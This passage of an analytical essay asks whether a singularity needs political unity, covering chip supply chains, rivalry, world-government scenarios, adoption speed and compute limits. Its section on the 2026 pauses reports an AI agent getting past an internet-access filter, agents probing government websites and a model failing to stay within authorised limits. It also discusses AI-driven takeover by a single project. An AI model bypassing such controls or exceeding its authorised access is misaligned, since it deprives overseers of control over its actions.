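The argument from materials is stronger, because no country makes advanced AI chips by itself. The table lists some of the main steps in making them and the companies that lead each step.

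| Step | Leading companies | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | United States |
| Software for chip design | Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| Machines that print the finest patterns | ASML | Netherlands |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss | Germany |
| Light-sensitive chemicals | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan |
| Making the chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |

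ASML is the only company that sells these machines, and it can't build them without Zeiss's mirrors. A chip designed in California may depend on all the other places in the table before it reaches a data centre. If any of them stopped exporting, production of the most advanced chips would slow or stop.

AI at its present scale needs trade among half a dozen governments and enough peace to keep ships and aircraft moving, but it doesn't need those governments to unite. They compete for factories and sometimes quarrel badly. In 2019, Japan tightened controls on chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, but the chipmakers kept producing while they looked for other suppliers. The most important step in chipmaking takes place in Taiwan, which neither the United States nor China formally recognises as a state.

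The chain also leaves out China, one of the two leading AI powers. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Dutch government has not let ASML sell its best chipmaking machines there. Computing power is scarcer for Chinese developers as a result, but they still build strong models with weaker chips, chips they bought earlier and chips made in China. Political division has therefore made AI research more expensive in one large country without ending it. A war over Taiwan would do far more damage, but countries can avoid war without sharing a government.

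### Rivalry as an engine

A well-known argument from European history challenges the claim that rivalry would stop the work. Walter Scheidel, a historian of the ancient world, argued in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe grew rich because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. After Rome fell, no ruler again controlled most of Europe's people, whereas in China successive dynasties reunited the empire. European states had to compete for trade, skilled workers and better weapons. A ruler who suppressed a useful invention risked losing to a neighbour who adopted it.

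The economic historian Joel Mokyr made a more careful version of the case in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). He thinks political division helped Europe because its scholars still shared something close to a single market for ideas. They wrote to each other across borders and judged each other's work by common standards, and a thinker who offended one ruler could move to another's territory or publish there. After the Church condemned Galileo, a Dutch printer published his last great book in Leiden.

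Political division alone does not explain rapid invention well. India was also divided for much of its history, and Europe was divided for more than a thousand years before the Industrial Revolution. China was highly inventive under the Song dynasty, which ruled a very large state, although it faced strong rivals to the north. Division also led European states to spend enormous sums fighting each other. Still, rapid invention has occurred amid political rivalry, which is enough to counter the claim that humanity must unite first.

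AI has developed in much the way Mokyr describes. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer design, and OpenAI, a competitor, built its GPT models on it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. Altman called the new competition invigorating and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Companies now publish less than they did in 2017, which weakens the sharing of ideas that Mokyr describes, but competition is as strong as ever.

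Governments also see AI as a contest, and a close race gives every government a reason to hurry. *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Draper, 2020) quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". It also cites Nick Bostrom's study of six twentieth-century technology races, in which the second country was never more than about five years behind the first. In the race to put a person into space, the gap was about a month.

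### Where division does harm

Politically separate states have a poor record on some kinds of shared project. In 2006, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. They planned to switch it on in 2016, but a 2024 schedule puts the start of research in 2034. Each partner wanted its own industry to make some of the parts, which made the machine harder to assemble. A world government might have managed better. But rival states have completed other projects, such as the eradication of smallpox, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War.

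States find it harder to agree to hold back. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have banned atomic weapons and put nuclear energy under United Nations control. It failed, and an arms race followed. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists problems that a divided world may be unable to solve. In most of them, including arms races and a scramble to seize resources in space, each party would be better off if all showed restraint, but none wants to be the only one to do so.

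A singularity requires people to build something, which rivals are good at, but they are bad at stopping or waiting until a machine is safe. Political division is therefore a reason to fear that a singularity will go badly, and if anything it makes an early one more likely.

War is the exception, because a nuclear war could clearly prevent a singularity. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge sketched several futures without one. In one of these, as summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2007), the great powers return to threatening each other with nuclear destruction, and after one "bad afternoon" humanity is back in the Stone Age and slowly dies out. But the United States and the Soviet Union avoided such a war for more than forty years without a common government, and a world state could have a civil war. The danger of war also lowers the probability that a singularity ever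 happens, without setting an earliest date for it.

In another of Vinge's futures without a singularity, education spreads, the population settles at about three billion, and humanity enjoys a long, peaceful golden age. Vinge assumed there would be no singularity, so the scenario proves nothing, but it raises the possibility that a united humanity would not want one.

A world government could also prevent a singularity by stagnating. Bostrom points out that when a single state adopts a ruinous policy, its rivals overtake it, its people leave or new ideas come in from abroad. None of these remedies would work under a single world government. In the fifteenth century, China's rulers ended Admiral Zheng He's ocean voyages, and nobody else in the empire could continue them. Columbus, by contrast, could take his plan to Spain after Portugal turned it down. Unity might bring a singularity closer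 by pooling resources, but it might also let one decision postpone it indefinitely.

### One civilisation to transform

Some people may think that a singularity requires unity by definition. They would argue that it can transform human civilisation only if there is a single civilisation, and today there are many.

The argument that humanity must first be politically united confuses how far a change reaches with what has to exist before it starts. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain and went on to change life on every continent, although there was no world state in 1780 and there still isn't one. People invented farming separately in the Middle East, China, Mexico and elsewhere, and it transformed nearly all of humanity even though most of these groups had never heard of each other. A change can spread across borders by trade, imitation or conquest, and people can send an AI model across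 a border in seconds as a computer file.

The argument also depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "one civilisation". If it means that people everywhere trade, communicate and use much the same technology, humanity already is one. If it means that everyone lives under one government, humanity isn't, but a singularity could still affect everyone, because Vinge's runaway "beyond any hope of control" could happen to two hundred countries at once.

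Only a definition like Teilhard's, in which the singularity is humanity becoming one mind, includes unity. Unity would then be part of the singularity rather than a cause of it, and machines that linked everyone's thoughts might produce that unity quickly.

### AI first, unity afterwards

Several writers expect the reverse order, in which advanced AI creates the single authority. Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Even a moral code would count if everyone followed it, enforced it on each other and acted together as a result. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that humanity or its descendants will eventually form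 a singleton. In one route he describes, a group gains a decisive lead in AI and stops everyone else from catching up.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes that route in more detail. The first project to build AGI decides whom its systems obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If an intelligence explosion follows, those systems soon become superintelligent. The project can then automate nearly the whole economy, quickly raise an army, disarm its rivals without bloodshed and block other attempts to build superintelligence. This makes it a world government in practice, even if no one planned that.

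Forethought, a research organisation, holds this view tentatively. How much power the project gains depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how few outsiders the project relies on. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government has far more force at the start and can take it over. Other countries might also threaten war, or threaten to withhold parts for making chips, unless they get access to the models. The chip supply chain shows that AI can advance without political unity, and it also gives the Netherlands, Japan and others some power to stop a single winner from imposing unity.

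Straus (2025), in *AI will create a World Government*, is much more confident. He notes that movements for world government have failed for more than a century, and that the idea has largely dropped out of discussion since the 1960s. He concludes that humans won't create one, but that a self-improving AGI could, and would have good reasons to, such as making the world and its own position more stable. Vice's *What If One Country Achieves the Singularity First* similarly predicts that the first country to build such an AI will probably rule the world indefinitely.

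Straus's conclusion that AGI must be coming soon if it is possible doesn't follow from his premise that whatever is possible becomes inevitable given enough time. He also assumes that the first AGI will race ahead of all the others. That might happen in a very fast intelligence explosion, but the leading developers have stayed close together so far. In the summer of 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 passed from an Anthropic model to an OpenAI model within weeks. If rivals are only months behind, the leader has only those months to turn its advantage into control of the world.

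Even the possibility that an intelligence explosion would bring about political unity weakens the argument that the singularity is far off, because if unity could come afterward, the lack of a world government today does not limit how soon the singularity could happen.

### Whether humanity ought to unite first

People can agree with all this and still think humanity should unite before it builds superintelligence. The consultant Dan Faggella puts the choice as "We unite or we fight." He expects extremely powerful AI between about 2040 and 2060, well before Wendt expects a world state, so he plainly doesn't think its arrival depends on unity, and he thinks people should hurry to unite.

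Draper's treaty is one of the more concrete proposals. He is worried about two kinds of war. In one, a country uses a superintelligence to conquer the world. In the other, the superintelligence goes to war on its own account. The first could turn into the second, because a machine trained for conquest might stop obeying the people who trained it. Draper's Universal Global Peace Treaty would

- make the existing peace between most states formal and end the practice of declaring war;
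- seek to settle the remaining wars between states, including frozen ones such as the Korean War;
- seek to end civil wars that might start a larger conflict;
- seek to prevent a pre-emptive attack on a country that was close to building a superintelligence;
- seek to bind the superintelligence itself, so that it would not wage war for a state or for its own ends.

The last aim is the hardest to achieve. A treaty restrains governments because they fear retaliation or value their reputation, but a machine powerful enough to conquer the world might have neither motive. The people who train the machine, rather than diplomats, would have to make it accept the treaty as a rule. Draper admits that the treaty wouldn't stop terrorists and other groups outside government control.

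His timing also looks doubtful. He hoped that a breakthrough in nuclear fusion, which he expected between about 2025 and 2035, would give governments another chance at the kind of agreement they failed to reach in 1946. American scientists used lasers to achieve a self-heating fusion reaction in 2021, and in 2022 they got more energy out of the fuel than the lasers had delivered. Neither result led to a peace treaty. A working fusion power station would be a bigger event, but it isn't clear why cheap energy would persuade rivals to give up war.

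Even if the treaty worked, its members would remain separate states, so one of the most ambitious proposals for peace before superintelligence would require much less than political unity. Forethought doesn't propose political unity either. It suggests that if the first AGI project might turn into a world government, a coalition of democracies should run the project under a temporary agreement, and that the countries left out should receive large benefits and credible promises of independence.

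One reason to stop short of full political unity is that it has dangers of its own. *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of world government, accepts that one government would make nuclear war, pandemics and dangerous technologies easier to manage. But with modern surveillance and no free country left to oppose it or take in refugees, a tyrannical world government might last forever. People who want unity first therefore have to specify what kind they want and be fairly sure of getting it.

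The duty to unite first would delay a singularity only if enough governments accepted it and could enforce it on the rest. The historian Michael Bess imagines such a world in a set of fictional scenes in *Plan B for strong AI* (2020). In these scenes, the world abolishes nuclear weapons in 2094, and a system of collective security stops a rogue government from building a superintelligence in 2109. Life with superintelligent machines comes a few years later. A degree of unity does have to come before a singularity in that story, but only because humanity is already united enough to enforce the delay.

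### The United States and China

An arrangement like that would need at least the United States and China, and by late 2026 they had agreed on very little. In November 2023, both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by 28 countries and the European Union that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both agreements were statements of principle, with no inspections or penalties.

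After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Trump also said the United States was not going to put on the brakes, so neither the channel nor the talks were an agreement to slow down.

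The incident channel could still be valuable. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline for a similar reason in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war. It let the two leaders clear up a dangerous misunderstanding within hours, but the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for another twenty years.

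## How adoption, supply and law slow things down

People who accept that humanity need not unite can still make the more moderate social argument that, even if machines improve quickly, institutions will limit how fast the world changes. Any new technology has to get past hospital committees, factory managers, regulators, power companies and town councils, which are slow even in countries that get along well.

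In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call even electricity and the internet "normal" technologies. They expect AI to be transformative in the same way, but they think its large effects on the economy and society will take decades.

### From a new model to a new way of working

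Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an invention to its effects into stages. Narayanan illustrated the latest version with computer programming in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine-learning conference in July:

1. Researchers improve the methods, in this case language models.
2. Companies turn the methods into products, such as agents that write code.
3. Early users try the products and learn what they are good for.
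4. Organisations, jobs and laws change to make full use of them.

He thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in programming. He guesses that firms may one day have AI write software for each team, instead of buying the same programs as everyone else. That could leave software companies with little to do.

Products take longer to build when mistakes can do serious damage. DeepMind's AlphaZero could teach itself chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no damage. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. That loop took over two decades because people would not let unproven cars learn by crashing.

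Users have reason to be careful too. The hospital software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

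Their main example of reorganised work is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric power and changed nothing else. The gains came when they rearranged whole factories around the production line, a change that took about forty years and also meant hiring and training workers differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. For example, a machine might design a new drug in an afternoon, but clinical trials often take ten to fifteen years.

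Narayanan has since added evidence about reliability. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks may succeed every time on the same 70%, in which case a company can give it those tasks and keep the rest for people. Or it may fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, in which case someone has to check everything. Ordinary tests give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team measured reliability separately and found that it rose by only five or ten percentage points over about two years in which accuracy rose sharply.

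He also argues that coding was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is finding out what customers need, and testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did all the coding instantly and changed nothing else, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

### What the AI 2027 authors reply

*AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month, takes the opposing view. In it, companies automate AI research in 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the same team at the AI Futures Project, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace. It conceded that good AI tools for predicting sepsis still did not exist, but cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their hospitals.

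Narayanan and Kapoor doubt such figures. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, though often for chores such as typing up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Doctors can say yes in a survey whether they asked a chatbot about a drug once or consult it about every patient, so the disagreement is partly about how much use counts as adoption.

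The AI Futures Project also disputes the driving example. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours, so the task does not require two decades. Current AI needs far more examples than a person does, but that could change. This is a good point about learning, and GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games strengthen it. But regulators would still want proof that a new kind of car was safe, and collecting it takes time however quickly the car learned.

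Both sides expect gradual change, but they mean different things by it. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint article in Asterisk, says that the *AI 2027* side expects progress to be continuous, without jumps, but to accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position on recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to it, though they admitted in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan called it achievable in the laboratory and said his framework holds "unless and until" something like it breaks the pattern.

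He still denies that recursive self-improvement would suddenly put everyone out of work, and he points out that the term covers very different achievements. Software that tries many small changes to an AI system and keeps the ones that work has existed for years. Replacing the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI would be much harder. Even so, a framework that makes an exception for recursive self-improvement can't be used to show that an intelligence explosion is far off.

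### Adoption so far

Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but spent only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours on it. The Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) cites more recent US Census Bureau figures showing that about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026.

That is a rise of about six percentage points a year. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031 and 90% by late 2037. Adoption often speeds up in the middle, so the real dates could be earlier. But a firm counts as a user even if it does very little with AI.

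Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if companies were buying a new technology before learning how to organise work around it. It could also be that the agents weren't reliable enough to save much money.

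In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens dislikes the word "normal" but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimates the delay in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He counts from the point when AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is his definition of AGI, and estimates how long three further developments will take.

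| Development after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |
| AI is obviously smarter than top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own laboratories and factories could produce a century of technology in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

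His figure of ten years for adoption is a rough guess. Personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, and AI has spread faster so far. He thinks AI could help with its own adoption by doing the work of the IT department a company would otherwise have to hire. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer wait, though he notes that it has delayed even Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

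On these figures, AI will probably surpass the best humans before ordinary firms have finished adopting the AI that matched them. But Alexander suggests that slow adoption could hold back technology itself, because new inventions usually come from many people tinkering with the previous ones. If each advance needs more than a year to spread before anyone can build on it, a century of progress can't fit into one year, however clever the machines are. This is a serious objection to a sudden singularity in the wide sense. It has less force against an intelligence explosion, because an AI laboratory can build on its own advances without waiting for them to spread.

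### Whether the loop needs customers

The AI Futures Project's central reply is that an AI company can put a new model to work on research before it has any outside users. AI laboratories are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so few of the barriers that slow down a hospital apply to them. The other users the project considers important are government and the armed forces. It adds that once the laboratories had superintelligence, they could use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

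Anthropic already works this way. Claude's share of the company's research rose to 26% while only about a fifth of American firms used AI. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has also roughly doubled in speed, more than the 1.5-fold limit implied by Narayanan's figure for coding. The comparison is loose, since METR doesn't credit AI with the whole speed-up. But it suggests that AI is helping with more than coding there, or that coding is a larger part of AI research than of ordinary software work.

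Narayanan would answer that self-improving AI may bring large gains in speed and efficiency, which are easy to check, but that creativity is harder because nobody knows how to test for it properly. This resembles the gap in judgement that the two rejected papers revealed in the study Kapoor co-wrote. This problem is a good reason to doubt that the loop will run without people, but it is unrelated to how many firms use AI.

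Adoption does affect the loop through funding. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, with much of it going to data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Investors will keep paying for this growth only if they expect customers to pay for the result. If firms kept using AI without earning more from it, the money could run short before an intelligence explosion began, in which case slow adoption would delay its start as well as its effects.

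For the same reason, laws about how people use AI mostly delay its effects. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places strict requirements on high-risk uses but doesn't stop a laboratory from using its own model to design the next one. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

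### Chips, power and permission to build

A shortage of computing power can delay the start directly, but supply has grown fast. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 26, 2026 was $96.2 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Some of that increase may reflect higher prices, but the industry still seems able to grow.

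Electricity supply is harder to expand. The largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If it ran at full power all year, it would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that all the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, so this one site could use 2% as much.

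The agency expected the total to more than double by 2030 and still come to less than 3% of the world's electricity. The difficulty is delivering so much electricity to one place. A new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in rich countries, and the agency thought about a fifth of planned data centres were at risk of delay. Companies can avoid some of the wait by generating their own power, as xAI did with gas turbines at its first site in Memphis.

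Memory is also scarce. Three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. One of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that it had already sold everything it would produce in 2026. Another, Micron, said in December 2025 that it expected the shortage to last beyond 2026. High prices encourage companies to build more factories, but each one takes years to build.

Local opposition also slows the construction of data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition in the United States, reported that local opponents had blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, more than the $64 billion it had counted between May 2024 and March 2025. These sums exaggerate how much capacity the country lost, because a developer who loses in one town can often build in another.

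How long such shortages could delay an intelligence explosion depends on how much more computing power it needs. If it needs eight times as much as laboratories have now, and their supply doubles every year, they will get there in three years. If shortages stretch the doubling time to two years, it will take six. If they need a thousand times as much, the same shortages would turn ten years into twenty. Nobody knows the right multiple, and better algorithms keep reducing it. Shortages could plausibly cause a delay of several years, but a delay of many decades would require supply to almost stop growing, or the multiple to be enormous.

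### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also slow down on purpose, as two leading ones did in 2026. OpenAI first paused after the July break-in at Hugging Face. It paused again after September 20, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the second pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

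| When it became public | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until August 28 |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks |
| By September 25 | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident of further safeguards |
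| September 28 | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

Stopping reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from what succeeds, delays the next model. Shelving a release may delay only public access, because the company may still use the model for research and so keep the research loop going. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's September pause went further because it stopped agents from using tools, which they need to run experiments.

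Two weeks is a short delay, and the pauses covered only some of the work. Anthropic kept finishing new models that summer and autumn despite its own pause, and METR still found faster progress at the company. The pauses do matter as a precedent, because they show that companies will stop valuable work when something frightens them enough.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic committed to having the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

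An evaluator can warn people about a dangerous model without slowing development. The coordinated pace would slow it, but no company can deliver that alone. Anthropic showed why in February, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

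### Ten years by agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the follow-up to *AI 2027*, proposes a much longer delay than OpenAI's two-week pause. In this scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast, superintelligence arrives in 2040. It would have arrived in 2030 if the companies had gone as fast as they could.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explained the plan in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare. In it, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027. By 2028 AI dominates the presidential election, and the candidates argue over whether to race through an intelligence explosion or make a deal with China to avoid one. The recommended path is the deal, which makes both countries far more open about their AI research so that neither fears a secret race. The delay is meant to give people time to solve several problems. Kokotajlo lists losing control of AI first,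 followed by the concentration of power in a few hands and a third world war.

The plan assumes that the government does what the authors recommend, which Kokotajlo admits is optimistic. He also regrets that nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks serious regulation at home would be easier to get and would make a deal more likely. He was encouraged by a petition signed by about 1,000 employees of AI companies, which asked for governments to have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it.

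Plan A is weak evidence that a delay will happen, especially given Trump's refusal to slow AI development. But it shows that someone can expect the machines to be ready by 2030 and still give a much later date for superintelligence. In that case the date depends on a political decision, and people who expect a late singularity because the technology is hard would be right about the timing but mistaken about the cause.

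### When the forecast changes the outcome

The expectation of a singularity might itself provoke such a decision. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that a belief about AI could prevent what it predicts. He contrasts this with a bank run, in which a bank fails, even if it was sound, because enough customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money.

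He defines a social singularity as a sudden break in society caused by the expected approach of a technological singularity. People begin to act as though the event were already under way or bound to happen. Their reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protests and regulatory delays do not count. It may come before the feared technology exists.

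Jedlička describes a possible conflict between people who depend on the AI industry for their living and defend it, and people who lose their jobs or independence and organise against it. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting success. But many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, and he thinks they may be better placed to organise. Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 partly to demand rules protecting their work from AI. He also expects countries to react differently because their institutions differ.

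He leaves open whether the reaction would succeed. It might stop AI from advancing, or governments might suppress the reaction and leave the industry stronger than before. The warnings might also go unheeded, and the technological singularity would follow anyway. He considers the timing very hard to predict, as with revolutions, which often surprise even their participants.

Jedlička's theory is compatible with so many outcomes that it can't be used to predict a date for the singularity, or even whether that date will move earlier or later. Fear of AI produced the employees' petition and Plan A. But the belief that AI will soon be enormously powerful also helps explain why companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and why governments are afraid to let a rival develop it first. So far that belief has probably hastened an intelligence explosion more than it has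 delayed one, since the spending has gone on for years and the pauses lasted weeks. A serious accident could quickly reverse that, though a backlash in one country would delay the start for everyone only if laboratories elsewhere stopped too.

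## From a list of conditions to a probability

A singularity can come no earlier than its slowest prerequisite. Nobody knows when each prerequisite will arrive, so forecasters usually pick a year and estimate the chance that all of them will be in place by then.

Suppose there are five prerequisites, and each has a 50% chance of being in place by 2045. If they are independent, like five coin tosses, the chance of getting all five is

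½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32,

or about 3%. If they stand or fall together, perhaps because a single breakthrough would deliver them all, the chance is 50%. It could even be zero, if two of the conditions rule each other out. Two people could therefore agree on every one of the five estimates and still differ by a factor of sixteen on the total.

The general rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B),

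and so on for longer lists. Each probability after the first has to describe a world in which the earlier conditions have already come true. If the first condition has a 50% chance and each of the other four has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the total is 20%. The result is also a ceiling, because a singularity might fail to happen even with every prerequisite in place.

Having more than one way to meet each condition raises the chance that all five are met. If each condition has an independent backup that also has a 50% chance, each is met 75% of the time, and the chance of all five rises from 3% to 24%. Backups help much less if they tend to fail for the same reason as the original. For example, a war over Taiwan could shut down both a chip factory there and a second one built as a backup.

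There may also be doubt about whether a condition is necessary at all. Let n be the probability that it is necessary and m the probability that the world will meet it in time. It prevents a singularity only if it is both necessary and unmet, so it multiplies the total by

1 − n(1 − m).

Someone might think there is a 10% chance that humanity must unite first, and only a 1% chance that it will unite by 2045. The factor for this condition is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.99, or about 0.90, which lowers the total probability by about a tenth. If unity were certainly necessary, the factor would be 0.01.

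### Ten steps to 0.4%

The fullest published calculation of this kind is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote for a contest run by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The contest asked about AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They called this transformative AGI and took human cost to be $25 an hour. This milestone is demanding and close to the HLMI of AI Impacts' surveys. Even an AI system smarter than any human would not reach it if it cost too much to run.

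One author, Ari Allyn-Feuer, managed AI products at the drug company GSK. The other, Ted Sanders, was an engineer at OpenAI who had done well in several forecasting competitions. Neither was hostile to AI. They listed ten steps and estimated the chance that each would happen by 2043, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The last column of the table shows the running product of these estimates.

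| Step | Chance, given earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI learns new work faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a long delay | 90% | 0.67% |
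| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The 40% for learning reflects a worry that AGI couldn't learn enough jobs in time. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself overnight, but it can't practise teaching children to swim that way. If AGI arrived in 2038, it would have only about five years to learn nearly every job in the world, including those that require slow practice with real people and objects.

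The cost condition has the lowest probability on the list, at 16%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared computers with the brain and guessed that doing the work of one synapse, a connection between two neurons, might take about a million calculations. Software and hardware together would then have to become at least 100,000 times more efficient. Sanders later said he could easily accept a figure ten to a hundred times lower for the synapse. That would raise the 16% by 10 to 20 percentage points, but the overall probability would still be below 1%.

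The last five estimates are less pessimistic than they look, because they give the chance that a disaster won't delay transformative AGI past 2043, which is higher than the chance that no disaster occurs. For example, the paper puts the chance of a severe depression over the twenty years at about 10%, and assumes that roughly half of such depressions would delay AGI long enough.

Readers who disagree can substitute their own numbers, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn that it will be hard to get a combined probability above 10%, because the ten estimates are multiplied together. Their own estimates have a geometric mean of about 58%. Even odds would require an average of 93%, which few people would give to so many separate claims about the next twenty years.

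### Objections to the calculation

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the suspected mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A person lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a modest probability, and gets a very low probability for something that may well happen. His main example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, Trump's chance was about 2%, and he won the nomination the following year. One surprising result can't show that a method is bad, since events with a 2% chance do happen. Defenders of the method point out that companies routinely and successfully multiply stages to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something. But those companies have measured the rate at each stage thousands of times, while there is no comparable data on how often civilisations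 invent AGI.

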